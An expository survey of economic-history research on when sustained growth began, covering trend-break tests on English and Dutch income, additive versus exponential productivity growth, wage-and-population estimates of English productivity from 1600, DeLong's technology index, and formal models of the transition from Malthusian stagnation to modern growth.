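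Van Zanden and Bolt object to the choice of decades. They argue that comparing peaks with troughs in a noisy series will almost inevitably show a cycle, whereas a fitted trend uses every year and allows for errors in each. They estimate trend growth of 0.17 percent a year for England between 1270 and 1822, and 0.20 percent for Holland between 1348 and 1807.

Their method is better than picking decades, but their results for shorter periods support Goldstone's account of growth in bursts more than they acknowledge. English income grew by 0.016 percent a year from 1353 to 1663, 0.79 percent from 1664 to 1707, and 0.32 percent from 1708 to 1822. At those rates, it rose by about 5 percent in the first three centuries and then by about 41 percent in the next 44 years.

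Holland's growth rates are steadier, at 0.23, 0.21 and 0.17 percent in three successive periods. However, each period's trend line is fitted separately, so the lines need not meet. The line for 1649–1807 starts about 16 percent below the end of the line for 1573–1648, according to the published coefficients. Income can therefore trend upward in both periods but drop between them, which is how two centuries of "persistent" growth can end so close to the level of the 1590s. The level can also jump at each break in the six-country study, so the same caution applies there.

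Broadberry (2020), in a reply also called *Dating the Great Divergence*, concedes that English growth before 1700 came largely in two bursts, but he focuses on what followed them. Income in Italy and Spain rose and then shrank again, while in Britain it stayed on a plateau after each rise until the next, even when population was growing. Goldstone's term covers both patterns, and Broadberry argues that if plateaus had been the norm, most of world history would show rising incomes.

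The British evidence favours Broadberry on this point. Income per person grew by 0.19 percent a year between 1700 and the 1750s and by 0.44 percent a year from the 1750s to the 1800s, while annual population growth rose from 0.30 to 0.77 percent. Goldstone believes these estimates overstate farm output. Broadberry replies that even if farm output per person fell by a quarter between 1750 and 1800, income would still have grown by 0.20 percent a year, rather than 0.39.

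Part of the dispute is over the definition of modern economic growth. Broadberry counts any lasting rise in income alongside rising population, while Goldstone requires strong growth and incomes above earlier peaks. Growth of 0.2 percent a year, which takes about 350 years to double income, is not strong, so Britain before 1750 can meet Broadberry's definition without meeting Goldstone's. The results also depend on the data. For England between 1250 and 1820, the short-cut method gives a rise in income of about 50 percent, compared with 150 percent from the output estimates. The series for Italy and Spain rely on the short-cut method, so those countries may have stagnated less than they appear to have.

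### Growth by constant amounts

All these tests define steady growth as a constant percentage increase each year. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) proposes that productivity instead rises by a constant amount. If it starts at 100 and gains 2.5 a year, growth is 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after forty years, when productivity has reached 200, and 1 percent after sixty. He finds that this describes the United States since 1947 well. On that view, American productivity growth has slowed because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level. Income per person can still rise by increasing amounts, because people also accumulate capital.

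Over longer periods the increment has to change, and Philippon puts the changes at about 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table sets productivity in 1930 at 100, and its last two columns convert his increments into percentages.

| Period | Yearly increment | Growth at the start (%) | Growth at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

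He formally tested only the last of these breaks, using American data, and the Bai and Perron procedure dates it to 1933. He had no productivity series for earlier centuries, so he inferred one from British income per person, assuming hours worked per person stayed constant. He also switched from British to American data in 1930, the year of the largest break. The increment rises ninefold at that break in the combined series but only about three and a half times in the American data alone, so the switch probably accounts for much of the jump.

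Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since compared the two kinds of growth more thoroughly in *Is Growth Additive?*, using American productivity data from 1890 to 2022 and leaving out 1942–46. In both models, the trend could drift over time.

1. For each year, they estimated the current trend from the data up to then and forecast productivity ten years ahead.
2. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.
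3. They added up the scores over time. The difference between the totals is the log Bayes factor, a measure of how far the data favour one model over the other.
4. They started with a 10 percent probability on the additive model and updated it with the scores, scaled down to a quarter so that a few odd years could not settle the matter.

The probability stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rose close to 100 percent. The additive model's average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model (0.068 against 0.158), and it forecast better in 22 of 23 countries. This is good evidence against constant percentage growth since the Second World War. The evidence is much weaker for earlier periods, since the American data up to 1960 could not distinguish between the models. Jones and colleagues accept that a model with milder acceleration than the exponential one might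 pass the test.

### The assumed trend and the breaks that appear

The same American data yield different breaks depending on whether growth is modelled as a constant yearly amount or a constant percentage. When Jones and colleagues allowed two breaks in the yearly amount, they found one clear rise in the 1930s and could hardly date a second break. When they allowed two breaks in the percentage rate, they found a rise around the 1940s and a fall around the 1950s or 1960s, so only the percentage model leaves a slowdown to explain.

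British dates vary for similar reasons. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, chose breaks by eye because they considered the automatic procedures unsuited to trend lines that join at the breaks and to shocks that carry over from year to year. They chose the Black Death, 1663, 1707 and 1822. Growth was 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.84 percent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03 percent after that. The six-country study dates the 1663 break to 1628 and the 1822 break to 1834. Crafts and Mills also report that imposing exactly two breaks on the British series, extended to 2011, puts them at 1582 and 1853.

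The break dates change again when the tests use total output instead of income per person. Crafts and Mills place the breaks after the Black Death at 1476 and 1781, with growth rising from 0.60 to 2.04 percent a year at the second. The 1781 break is much closer to the traditional date of the Industrial Revolution. A curve fits output after 1781 even better, with growth peaking at 2.27 percent in 1857.

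This last result reflects a general weakness of break tests, which compare a bent line with a straight one. If growth speeds up smoothly, the bent line fits better, and the researcher reports a break at a date when nothing particular happened. Rejecting a constant growth rate is therefore weak evidence for a sudden change, unless the researcher has also tried a smooth curve and found that it fits worse than the bent line.

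### How long a change takes to detect

A real change in growth can take centuries to detect. Suppose a researcher knows the old average growth rate exactly, and each year's growth is an independent draw around the current average with standard deviation *σ*. The average measured over the *n* years after the change has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. For a rise of *Δ* to equal at least two standard errors, *n* must be at least (2*σ*/*Δ*)².

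| Standard deviation of yearly growth (points) | Rise in average growth (points) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.3 | 900 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

The top row resembles a pre-industrial economy, with large swings caused by harvests and disease and a small improvement in the trend. The bottom row resembles a modern economy with a very large acceleration. For comparison, Philippon finds that American productivity growth since the war has a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points and that one year's growth does not tend to carry over into the next.

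These figures are optimistic even if their assumptions hold. After 900 years, the measured rise would pass the threshold only half the time, and a four-in-five chance would take about 1,800 years. The wait would be longer still if the researcher had to estimate the old average or search for the date of the break. In the bottom row, one good year would pass the test, but it could be a rebound from a recession, so a cautious observer would want at least one more.

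A change in growth can be detected much sooner if shocks to income fade. Independent shocks to growth are permanent shocks to income, so a bad harvest lowers income in every later year. If income instead returns to its trend, the bad year and the recovery largely cancel out. When deviations from trend are independent with standard deviation *s*, the estimated slope of the trend has a standard error of about √12 × *s*/*n*^1.5, which shrinks far faster than *σ*/√*n*. Yearly growth with a standard deviation of 4.5 points then implies an *s* of about 3.2 percent, and a rise of 0.3 points in growth can be detected in about 18 years.

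Real shocks lie between these extremes. Crafts and Mills estimate that British shocks had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percent and took several years to fade, which raises the effective *s* to about 18 percent and the wait to roughly 55 years. Their standard error for British trend growth depends heavily on the assumed behavior of the trend and shocks. With a flexible trend that can drift from year to year, it is about 0.8 points, and no two periods differ significantly. With straight segments and fading shocks, it falls below 0.1 points, and the acceleration after 1663 is clear.

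## Wages and population as evidence of productivity in England

Tests for breaks in income per person can miss technical progress entirely, because in a Malthusian economy the gains go into a larger population. The model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) accordingly assumes that technology limits the size of the population. To find when technology began to improve in England, a researcher therefore needs data on both wages and population, and a rule for combining them.

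Inferring productivity from wages and population requires knowing how far wages would fall if population rose and nothing else changed. Suppose that doubling the population on the same land cuts wages by 30 percent. If a country's population doubled and its wages stayed the same, its productivity must have risen by about 43 percent to offset that fall, because 1/0.7 is about 1.43. The main difficulty is estimating the true size of the fall.

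### The labour demand curve

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that figure for England and use it to trace productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model has output *Y*, a fixed amount of land *Z*, labour *L* and productivity *A*:

*Y* = *A* *Z*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*)

1. An employer goes on hiring until the last worker adds exactly as much output as the wage costs. In this model the last worker adds (1 − *α*) *A* (*Z*/*L*)^*α*, so that is the wage.
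2. Taking logarithms, and folding the fixed land into a constant, gives: log wage = constant + log productivity − *α* × log population.
3. With productivity unchanged, 1 percent more people lowers the wage by *α* percent, since each worker has less land. This relation is the labour demand curve.
4. Higher productivity raises the wage at every level of population, so it shifts the whole curve upwards.

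The method needs only wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for these centuries. The wages are Gregory Clark's figures for unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. The population data come from parish registers after 1540 and from the records of individual villages and manors before that. Clark had turned those early records into a national series, but he assumed that productivity did not change between 1520 and 1540. Bouscasse and colleagues used his village-level trend instead, to avoid assuming part of what they were trying to estimate.

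One equation cannot identify both *α* and productivity, since wages might rise because there are fewer workers or because each produces more. The Black Death helps because it killed about a third of the English for reasons unrelated to farming technique, so the change in wages around it mostly reflects the loss of people. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a statute of 1351 had capped wages at pre-plague levels. The comparison gives an *α* of 0.70.

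At that value, halving the population raises wages by 62 percent, because 2^0.7 is 1.62. If the population then doubles back to its old level and productivity has not changed, wages fall by 38 percent, returning to where they began. If wages fall by only 20 percent, they are still 1.62 × 0.8 = 1.30 times their original level with the original number of people, so the curve has shifted and productivity is 30 percent higher.

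A slope *α* of 0.70 is consistent with landowners receiving 46 percent of all output, given a plausible degree of substitution between land and labour. If the two are poor substitutes, wages react more sharply to population than the landowners' share would suggest. Taking *α* itself as that share would give 70 percent, which is hard to believe.

### When the curve began to move

On a chart of wages against population, the points for England from 1250 to about 1600 move up and down a single line. Population grew until 1300 and wages fell. Repeated plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. Over the next century and a half the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century the points begin to move off the line,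 towards both higher wages and a larger population.

To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues let average productivity growth change twice. They assumed that the second change, the Industrial Revolution, came in 1810 rather than estimating its date. For the first, they estimated the probability of every possible date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600. In the simplest model, there is a 59 percent probability that the change came before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it came before 1680. Their fuller models strongly favour 1600. If they are right, growth began too early for the Glorious Revolution of 1688 to have started it.

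The table gives average productivity growth in percent per decade under three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital and population responses | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The last row is the preferred one. In that version, productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

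The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 has a 95 percent interval of −1 to 1 percent a decade. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of 0.4 percent a decade, which is within that range. The English evidence rules out medieval growth at the pace of the seventeenth century, but it is consistent with either stagnation or very slow growth.

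The date of 1600 is somewhat earlier than the breaks in English income per person, which the studies in the previous section place at 1628 and 1663. That order makes sense because England's population was still growing in the early seventeenth century, and the first gains in productivity would have gone partly into feeding more people.

### The falling importance of land

The choice of model matters most after 1810, when estimates of growth range from 5 to 19 percent a decade, mostly because the models treat land differently.

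In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied nearly nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales. All three required land to grow fodder, food and trees. By 1850, total energy use was 28 times as large, and coal supplied 92 percent of it. A growing population no longer pressed on a fixed supply of energy in the same way, so *α* should have fallen.

Bouscasse and colleagues use rents to infer how far land's importance in production fell. After 1760 the workforce and the capital stock grew very rapidly. If land had stayed as important as before, that growth would have driven rents up enormously, but they rose only modestly. The full model's estimate of *α* accordingly drops from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860.

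Once the model includes capital, the slope of the labour demand curve is *α*/(1 − *β*), where *β* measures the importance of capital. That slope was 0.70 before 1760 and about 0.45 in 1860. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, which alone would have cut wages by 57 percent at the old slope but 42 percent at the new one. Wages in fact rose, so a researcher who keeps the old slope has to assume a much larger increase in productivity, and finds an exaggerated break in 1810.

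These results are consistent with a large Industrial Revolution. "Productivity" here means whatever the model does not otherwise explain. Replacing horses with steam engines is technical progress in the ordinary sense, but the preferred version counts much of it as a change in the structure of production. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that this classification depends on how detailed a model one wants.

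The low figure also depends on a large rise in the workers' share of output. In a model of this type, that share equals the exponent on labour, which rises from 0.23 to 0.36 between 1760 and 1860. This change alone would raise wages by more than half if output per worker stayed the same. If the workers' share rose by less, productivity must explain more of the rise in wages, and the true acceleration after 1810 was more than 5 percent a decade.

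### How strongly population responded

The fuller model also includes Malthus's side of the story, in which population growth depends on income:

population growth = constant + *γ* × log income + plagues and other shocks

The estimate of *γ*, the response of population growth to real wages, is 0.03 per decade if people always worked the same number of days a year. On this estimate, the 161 percent rise in real wages between 1270 and 1440 added only about 3 percentage points to population growth per decade. The interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, which includes zero. When the model allows days worked to vary, *γ* is 0.09, which is clearly positive but still small.

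The half-life is the time population takes to recover half of what it lost in a plague. Each decade the gap closes by a fraction *γα*/(1 − *β*), which is about 2 percent with constant days and 6 percent with varying days, giving half-lives of 356 and 115 years. Earlier estimates, from data starting in 1540, span the same range. The demographers Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson found 107 years in 2002, and Crafts and Mills found 431 years in 2009.

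With feedback this slow, people in a Malthusian economy need not live near subsistence. Steady productivity growth raises wages until population grows fast enough to stop the rise, and wages rise further when population responds more weakly. In the version of the model where days worked vary, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade eventually doubles the wage even with the pre-industrial value of *α*, and growth of 6 percent quadruples it. Efflorescences lasting several centuries are therefore no evidence against Malthus. By 1860 land was less important, and growth of 6 percent a decade would have raised wages 18-fold in the long run even if birth rates had never fallen.

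### Why wages stood still

English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and in other wage series the pause lasts a few decades into the nineteenth century. Friedrich Engels, writing in 1845, blamed capitalists for taking the gains from industry. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation, in which productivity grew but population grew fast enough to cancel the effect on wages. Britain's population grew by 0.77 percent a year in the second half of the eighteenth century. If a 1 percent rise in population lowers wages by 0.70 percent, that growth would reduce wages by 0.54 percent a year, more than enough to cancel productivity growth of 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Robert Allen, using different data and methods, also concluded that wages would have risen without population growth, though in his model slow capital accumulation also contributed to the stagnation.

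The English model, however, does little to distinguish between these explanations. It calculates productivity from wages and population, so some combination of productivity and population will always account for the wages. It also estimates that the workers' share of output was rising, the opposite of what Engels described, but this estimate assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output.

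### Clark's series and the disputed assumptions

Clark's series is the most comprehensive earlier measure of English productivity, and it shows no gain between the fifteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth. Clark averaged the growth of wages, land rents and returns on capital, weighting each by its share of national income, because if the same inputs yield more output, the income of workers, landowners or owners of capital must rise. But the series swings so much that Clark wrote that, unless the swings were measurement error, they implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. The lack of growth is also hard to reconcile with Allen's estimate that farm productivity rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850.

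An appendix to the working paper, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), traces where the two series part company.

- Clark's best-known version, from 2010, contains an error that produces a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. He corrected it in 2016.
- He weighted each change by the previous period's income shares. Using the average of the two periods brings his series closer to theirs, especially before 1600.
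- His estimates of rents are fragile. Between 1250 and 1500 they fall by 32 percent in the 2010 version and rise by 45 percent in the 2016 version.
- To calculate labour's share, he assumed that 34 percent of the population worked 300 days a year in every century.

When Bouscasse and colleagues put their own wages, rents, returns and shares into Clark's formula, they get almost exactly their own result, so the disagreement is about inputs, not method. Their inputs are not all better than Clark's, since they infer rents before 1760 from their model, while Clark used actual but noisy records. The case for their series is that it relies on wages and population, which are well recorded, and that it fits better with Allen's findings on farms. Clark's less formal reading of wages and population is also close to theirs. According to Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, Clark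 dates the change to the 1630s or 1640s.

Robinson mainly objects to the assumption that the labour market was competitive. Many English people farmed under customary tenures, on open fields and commons, and did not sell their labour to the highest bidder. He also cites women's wages after the Black Death as a sign that the market was far from competitive. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building labourers partly because their work was relatively voluntary, unlike a serf's. They point out that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, only the constant in the equation would change.

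If the underpayment shrank over time, the resulting rise in wages would look like productivity growth. For example, if workers received 80 percent of what they added to output in 1600 and all of it by 1800, wages would rise by a quarter for that reason alone. That rise would appear in the full model as productivity growth of nearly 0.9 percent a decade, a little under half of the estimated 2 percent. A shift of that size could make the growth after 1600 look much faster than it was, but only a much larger one could account for all of the estimated growth.

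The number of days people worked is also uncertain. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that the English worked far fewer days after the Black Death, returned to the old number by the early seventeenth century, and then worked more still. More working days mean more labour on the same land, which lowers the daily wage, so productivity must have grown faster to keep wages where they were. With these figures, estimated productivity growth rises to 3 percent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 6 percent after 1810. Earlier work by Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf found only modest changes in working days. The estimated break stays at 1600 with either set of figures, and also with the wages of farm labourers or craftsmen, or with Broadberry's lower population estimates for the Middle Ages.

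### A technology index for the world

DeLong, who compiled the income series back to one million BCE, applies a similar correction to the whole world. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he defines an index of technology as income per person multiplied by the square root of population. The index's growth rate is the growth rate of income per person plus half the growth rate of population, which is the English equation with *α* set at 0.5 instead of estimated.

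DeLong argues for using the square root of population by ruling out exponents of 0 and 1. An exponent of 0 would make technology equal to income per person, as if the number of people sharing the world's resources made no difference. An exponent of 1 would make it equal to total output, as if extra people added nothing to output by themselves. He chooses the midpoint and invites better ideas.

A calculation in DeLong's (2026) lecture *Theories of Economic History III* shows how much the correction can matter. He guesses that between 70,000 BCE and 3000 BCE, as hunters became farmers, income per person fell from 1,600 to 1,200 dollars a year while population grew from 5,000 to 45 million. The index rises by a factor of √9,000 × 0.75, or about 71, even though people were a quarter poorer. That is less than 0.01 percent a year over 67,000 years. The 5,000 are a small group from whom most living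 people descend. Starting with the 400,000 people he mentions in the wider communities that left us useful genes would roughly halve the rate.

For later periods, he puts technology growth at 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1770 and at least 2.1 percent after 1870, which he considers the great watershed. He lists a rate of 0.33 percent a year for 1770 to 1870, but in the text he describes a jump in 1870 from 0.45 percent. His index rises from 0.71 in 1770 to 1.0 in 1870, or 0.34 percent a year, so the listed rate is right and the text understates the jump.

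The square root affects the growth rates a good deal and the date less. An older table by DeLong gives the incomes and populations behind the index. World income per person rises from $1,000 in 1500 to $1,100 in 1770, $1,300 in 1870 and $12,000 in 2020. Over the same years, population rises from 480 million to 875 million, 1.3 billion and 7.8 billion. Recalculating the index with other exponents gives these growth rates in percent per year.

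| Exponent on population | 1500–1770 | 1770–1870 | 1870–2020 | Rise at 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (income per person) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 8.9-fold |
| 0.5 (DeLong) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 2.08 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.7 (the English slope) | 0.19 | 0.44 | 2.32 | 5.2-fold |
| 1 (total output) | 0.26 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 4.8-fold |

The rate for 1770 to 1870 more than triples from the top row to the bottom row, but in every row growth rises more at 1870 than at 1770. Using a lower exponent after 1870, when land mattered less, would not strengthen the case for an earlier break. With an exponent of 0.25, the rate for those years is still 1.78 percent, almost five times DeLong's rate for the previous century.

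The income figures are a more serious weakness, since they are as conjectural as those in DeLong's earlier series. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026), he calls the numbers guesses, "not just empirically but conceptually shaky", and revises them. In the revised estimates, technology grows by 20 percent a century from 1600 to 1775 (about 0.18 percent a year), by 80 percent over the following century (about 0.59 percent a year), and by about 2 percent a year since. The growth rate more than triples at both 1775 and 1875, and the 1875 change stands out only when measured in percentage points.

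Maddison's growth rates put the break at other dates. If technology growth equals income growth plus half of population growth, world technology grew by 0.19 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.74 percent from 1820 to 1870, 1.70 percent from 1870 to 1913, 1.35 percent from 1913 to 1950 and 3.89 percent from 1950 to 1973. The largest proportional rise is at 1820, and the largest in percentage points is at 1950. DeLong's break at 1870 depends much more on his income guesses and the dates he uses to divide history than on the square root.

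## Formal models of the change from stagnation to growth

Wages, population and technology indexes can show when growth accelerated, but they don't explain why it stayed slow for thousands of years and then sped up. Between 1990 and 2002, economists published several models in which one set of equations produces both the stagnation and the later growth. Most of them start from the Malthusian mechanism and differ in what allows incomes to keep rising.

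### A technology that needs no land

Land holds incomes down only while production depends on it. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a model they published in its final form in 2002, therefore let people make the same good in two ways:

farm output = *A* *K*^0.1 *N*^0.6 *L*^0.3

factory output = *B* *K*^0.4 *N*^0.6

Here *K* is capital, *N* is workers, *L* is land, and *A* and *B* are the productivity of each method. Both kinds of productivity grow at constant rates that nothing in the model explains. Factories open once they can cover their costs at the wage *w* and the price of capital *r* that prevail on farms, which happens when

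*B* > (*r*/0.4)^0.4 × (*w*/0.6)^0.6

Hansen and Prescott's own parameter values show how the switch works.

1. Suppose a farm worker produces 100 units a year. The exponents are also shares of income, so 60 go to wages, 10 to the owners of capital and 30 to the landowner.
2. At those prices the cheapest way to run a factory is with four times as much capital per worker. A factory then pays 60 in wages, 40 for capital and no rent, so it breaks even at 100 units per worker.
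3. If a factory worker could produce only 30 units, nobody would build a factory.
4. Factory productivity grows by 51.8 percent per generation of 35 years, so potential output per factory worker rises to 46, then 69, then 105. In the third generation factories make a profit, and people build them.
5. Farm productivity meanwhile grows by 3.2 percent per generation. Population grows by 11 percent, just enough to keep the farm wage at 60, so the break-even point never moves.

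The switch is inevitable because a growing quantity must eventually pass a fixed one, and nothing else about the economy has to change at that moment. Once factories open, workers leave the farms, those who remain have more land each, and wages start to rise. In the simulation, less than 1 percent of labour and capital remains on farms after three generations. Income per person then approaches steady growth of about 2 percent a year, and population growth no longer holds income back because factories need no land.

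Hansen and Prescott cite the fall in the value of American farmland, from 88 percent of annual GDP in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990, as evidence that land lost its importance. But farmland was still worth 78 percent of GDP in 1900, so the decline was much slower than in their simulation. Estimates for England by Bouscasse and colleagues show a similarly slow decline, with land still more than half as important in 1860 as before industrialisation. English productivity had also been growing since about 1600, long before factories, although shipping or urban crafts could count as early uses of the landless technology.

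A harder problem is that factory technology has to become more productive for centuries before anyone uses it. The rate, about 1.2 percent a year, comes from income growth since the Second World War. At that rate, a factory worker a thousand years before the switch would have produced about 1/150,000 as much as one at the switch. No historical record could confirm or refute that figure. The model's steady percentage growth after the switch is also doubtful, since *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) found that constant yearly increases describe American productivity since the war better.

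### Schooling and smaller families

Hansen and Prescott imposed the path of population growth instead of explaining it. In their model, population growth rises until living standards have doubled, then falls to zero by the time people are 18 times as rich, roughly as in historical data. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, made the fall in fertility part of the transition to growth. Their central idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date and schooling becomes worth paying for.

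Four relations drive the model:

- Technology improves at a rate *g* that rises with the schooling of the workforce and with the size of the population.
- Parents buy schooling *e* for their children only if *g* is above a threshold. Beyond it, faster progress means more schooling.
- The number of children per parent is *n* = (share of time spent on children) / (*a* + *b e*), where *a* is the time that any child takes and *b e* is the extra time for schooling.
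- Effective land per worker, which is land multiplied by technology and divided by the workforce, changes by a factor of (1 + *g*)/*n* in each generation.

For example, suppose parents spend 24 percent of their time on children and each unschooled child takes 20 percent. Each parent then has 1.2 children. The model gives every child a single parent, so one child per parent would keep the population constant, and 1.2 makes it grow by 20 percent per generation. If technology also improves by 20 percent per generation, it offsets the population growth, and effective land per worker and income stay the same. If progress speeds up to 50 percent and parents respond with schooling that takes another 4 percent of their time per child, they have 0.24/0.24 = 1 child each. The population stops growing, and effective land per worker rises by half in one generation.

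A growing population triggers the escape from stagnation. Under Malthusian conditions, technology improves slowly and population grows with it. More people produce more ideas, so technology improves faster, a feedback that Kremer also used. Progress eventually passes the threshold and parents start to pay for schooling. Educated workers then speed up progress, which raises the value of schooling further. Fertility doesn't fall immediately, because poor parents have to spend most of their time earning enough to eat, and higher wages at first let them raise more children. Once they are safely above subsistence, the demand for schooling outweighs this effect and brings population growth down.

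The sequence resembles what happened in western Europe. Life expectancy in England rose from 33 to 40 years between the 1740s and the 1840s, and better-off people married more. Fertility in England and Wales did not peak until 1871. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–10. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Population growth absorbed two-thirds of the growth in western Europe's output between 1500 and 1820, 40 percent from 1820 to 1870, and 20 percent from 1929 to 1990.

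Galor, in *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, concludes that lower fertility let economies turn more of their technical progress into income per person. The English labour demand curve had a slope of about 0.45 in 1860, which implies that slowing population growth by one percentage point adds about 0.45 points to yearly wage growth. In England, however, this gain came at least half a century after wages had begun their lasting rise, so the fall in fertility cannot have started the growth, though it may have made it much faster. The models also differ on whether slower population growth is necessary. Galor and Weil need it because they keep land in production forever, while Hansen and Prescott could do without it because they let land drop out.

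Economists also disagree about why fertility fell. Some argue that higher incomes lead parents to want fewer and better-educated children. Others point to women's rising wages, which increased the earnings lost to childcare, or to children becoming a financial cost to their parents instead of a source of support. Fertility peaked in Germany in 1875, only four years after England, although Germany was considerably poorer. If higher incomes had caused the decline, it should have begun much earlier in the richer country. The timing fits a shared cause such as faster technical change, but two countries are weak evidence. India's green revolution, the spread of new crop varieties from the 1960s, better supports the link from technology to schooling. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that it raised the return to schooling and that enrolment rose in response.

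The population trigger fits England less well. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, so its own population cannot explain why productivity began to grow around 1600 and not three centuries earlier. The explanation works only if ideas circulated among a much larger population. Kremer estimates that the world had about 50 percent more people in 1600 than in 1300. Galor and Weil accept that their model does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology and medicine invented elsewhere. Galor later expanded the model into "unified growth theory" and argues that forces in the distant past also help explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

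### Ideas and the reward for inventors

The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tried to match a model to actual numbers from 25,000 BCE onwards. People in it divide their time between working and raising children, and workers either produce goods or look for ideas. In each period:

output = *A* × (workers producing goods)^(2/3) × land^(1/3)

new ideas = *δ* × (workers looking for ideas)^0.75 × *A*^0.5

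*A* is the stock of ideas. The exponent of 0.75 allows for people discovering the same thing twice, and the exponent of 0.5 means that old ideas help in finding new ones. The share of workers looking for ideas equals *π*, the share of output that goes to inventors. Jones treats *π* as a measure of property rights, broadly defined to include patents, prizes and patronage.

Incomes can escape stagnation only if new ideas raise them by more than crowding lowers them. When population grows by 1 percent, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 0.75/(1 − 0.5) = 1.5 percent, while the shortage of land lowers income per person by a third of a percent. The net gain is about 1.17 percent, so a larger population eventually makes people richer. If ideas became much harder to find as they accumulated, with an exponent on *A* below −1.25 instead of 0.5, the effect of crowding would be larger, and incomes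 would not keep rising even though technology would improve forever.

In Jones's model, as in Galor and Weil's, fertility first rises with income and then falls. Higher wages leave people more to spend on children after covering subsistence, but they also increase the earnings parents give up when they spend time on children. The second effect is larger once people are well off. People also live longer as they get richer.

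With *π* fixed at half a percent, the simulation produces thousands of years of near-stagnation and then a sharp rise around the right time, but the simulated population is too large throughout. Jones then chose a value of *π* for each period so that the simulated population exactly matched Kremer's figures. When population grew too slowly for any positive value to fit, he set *π* to zero and also lowered productivity to represent war, plague or famine.

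On these numbers, the yearly flow of ideas was about 110,000 times as large in the twentieth century as at the start. Jones breaks this increase into the product of three factors, which are 108 from a larger population, 4 from earlier discoveries and 245 from better rewards for inventors. The model may also explain why earlier efflorescences died out. In it, inventors receive about the same share of output in 4000 BCE as in the nineteenth century, but the world population grows from 7 million to 900 million between those dates. Population growth alone makes the flow of ideas nearly 40 times as large. Good institutions could do little when the population was small, and if they then decayed, population growth soon used up the gains.

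In Jones's model, some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least with these parameters, but the one that happened, with its large gains in the twentieth century, was not. It would have come more than 300 years later if rewards for inventors had stayed at their nineteenth-century level.

The result depends heavily on *π*, which nobody measured. Jones assumed a value of 5 percent for the twentieth century and inferred the earlier values from population. Anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing, universities or the scientific method, would therefore show up as better property rights. Some of the inferred values are also implausible. In the model, humanity produces no new ideas between 500 BCE and 600 CE, or in the seventeenth century, when Newton was working and English productivity was taking off. These gaps arise because estimated population grew slowly in those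 periods, and the estimates are largely guesswork.

The simulated incomes are a better test, because Jones did not adjust *π* to fit them. They rise by only 0.08 percent a year in the nineteenth century, less than a sixth of the pace in Maddison's estimates for the world after 1820. The version that matches population exactly does not reproduce the first century of modern growth. In that version, population growth also peaks in 2025, about sixty years late, and world population reaches almost 26 billion in 2100.

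### Luck

In all three models the escape comes eventually, given the right parameters. Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1994), in *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, a model that first appeared in 1990, allow an economy to stay poor forever. They assume that education is more productive where people are already educated, because it takes educated people to teach. They also assume that parents with many children give less weight to the future of each one. Parents invest in a child's education only if

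return on education ≥ 1 / (weight on each child's future consumption)

If that weight is one-third, for example, education has to return at least three times what it costs. In a poor country with large families and few teachers, the return is lower than that, so parents don't invest, and the next generation faces the same choice. In a rich country, the return is high and families are small, so each generation keeps investing in education. Both situations are stable. A country moves towards wealth if its level of education is above a threshold between the two, and falls back if it is below.

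A large enough shock can push a country over the threshold, and even a temporary one may be enough if people acquire enough education before it ends. A war or other disaster could also push a rich country back. Becker and colleagues conclude that historians give too little weight to accidents and good fortune. Evidence that countries grew rich without any unusual shock, or that returns to education were high where few people were educated, would count against the model. The model also does not easily explain a slow start like England's, because in the model a country close to the threshold should move away from it at an increasing pace.

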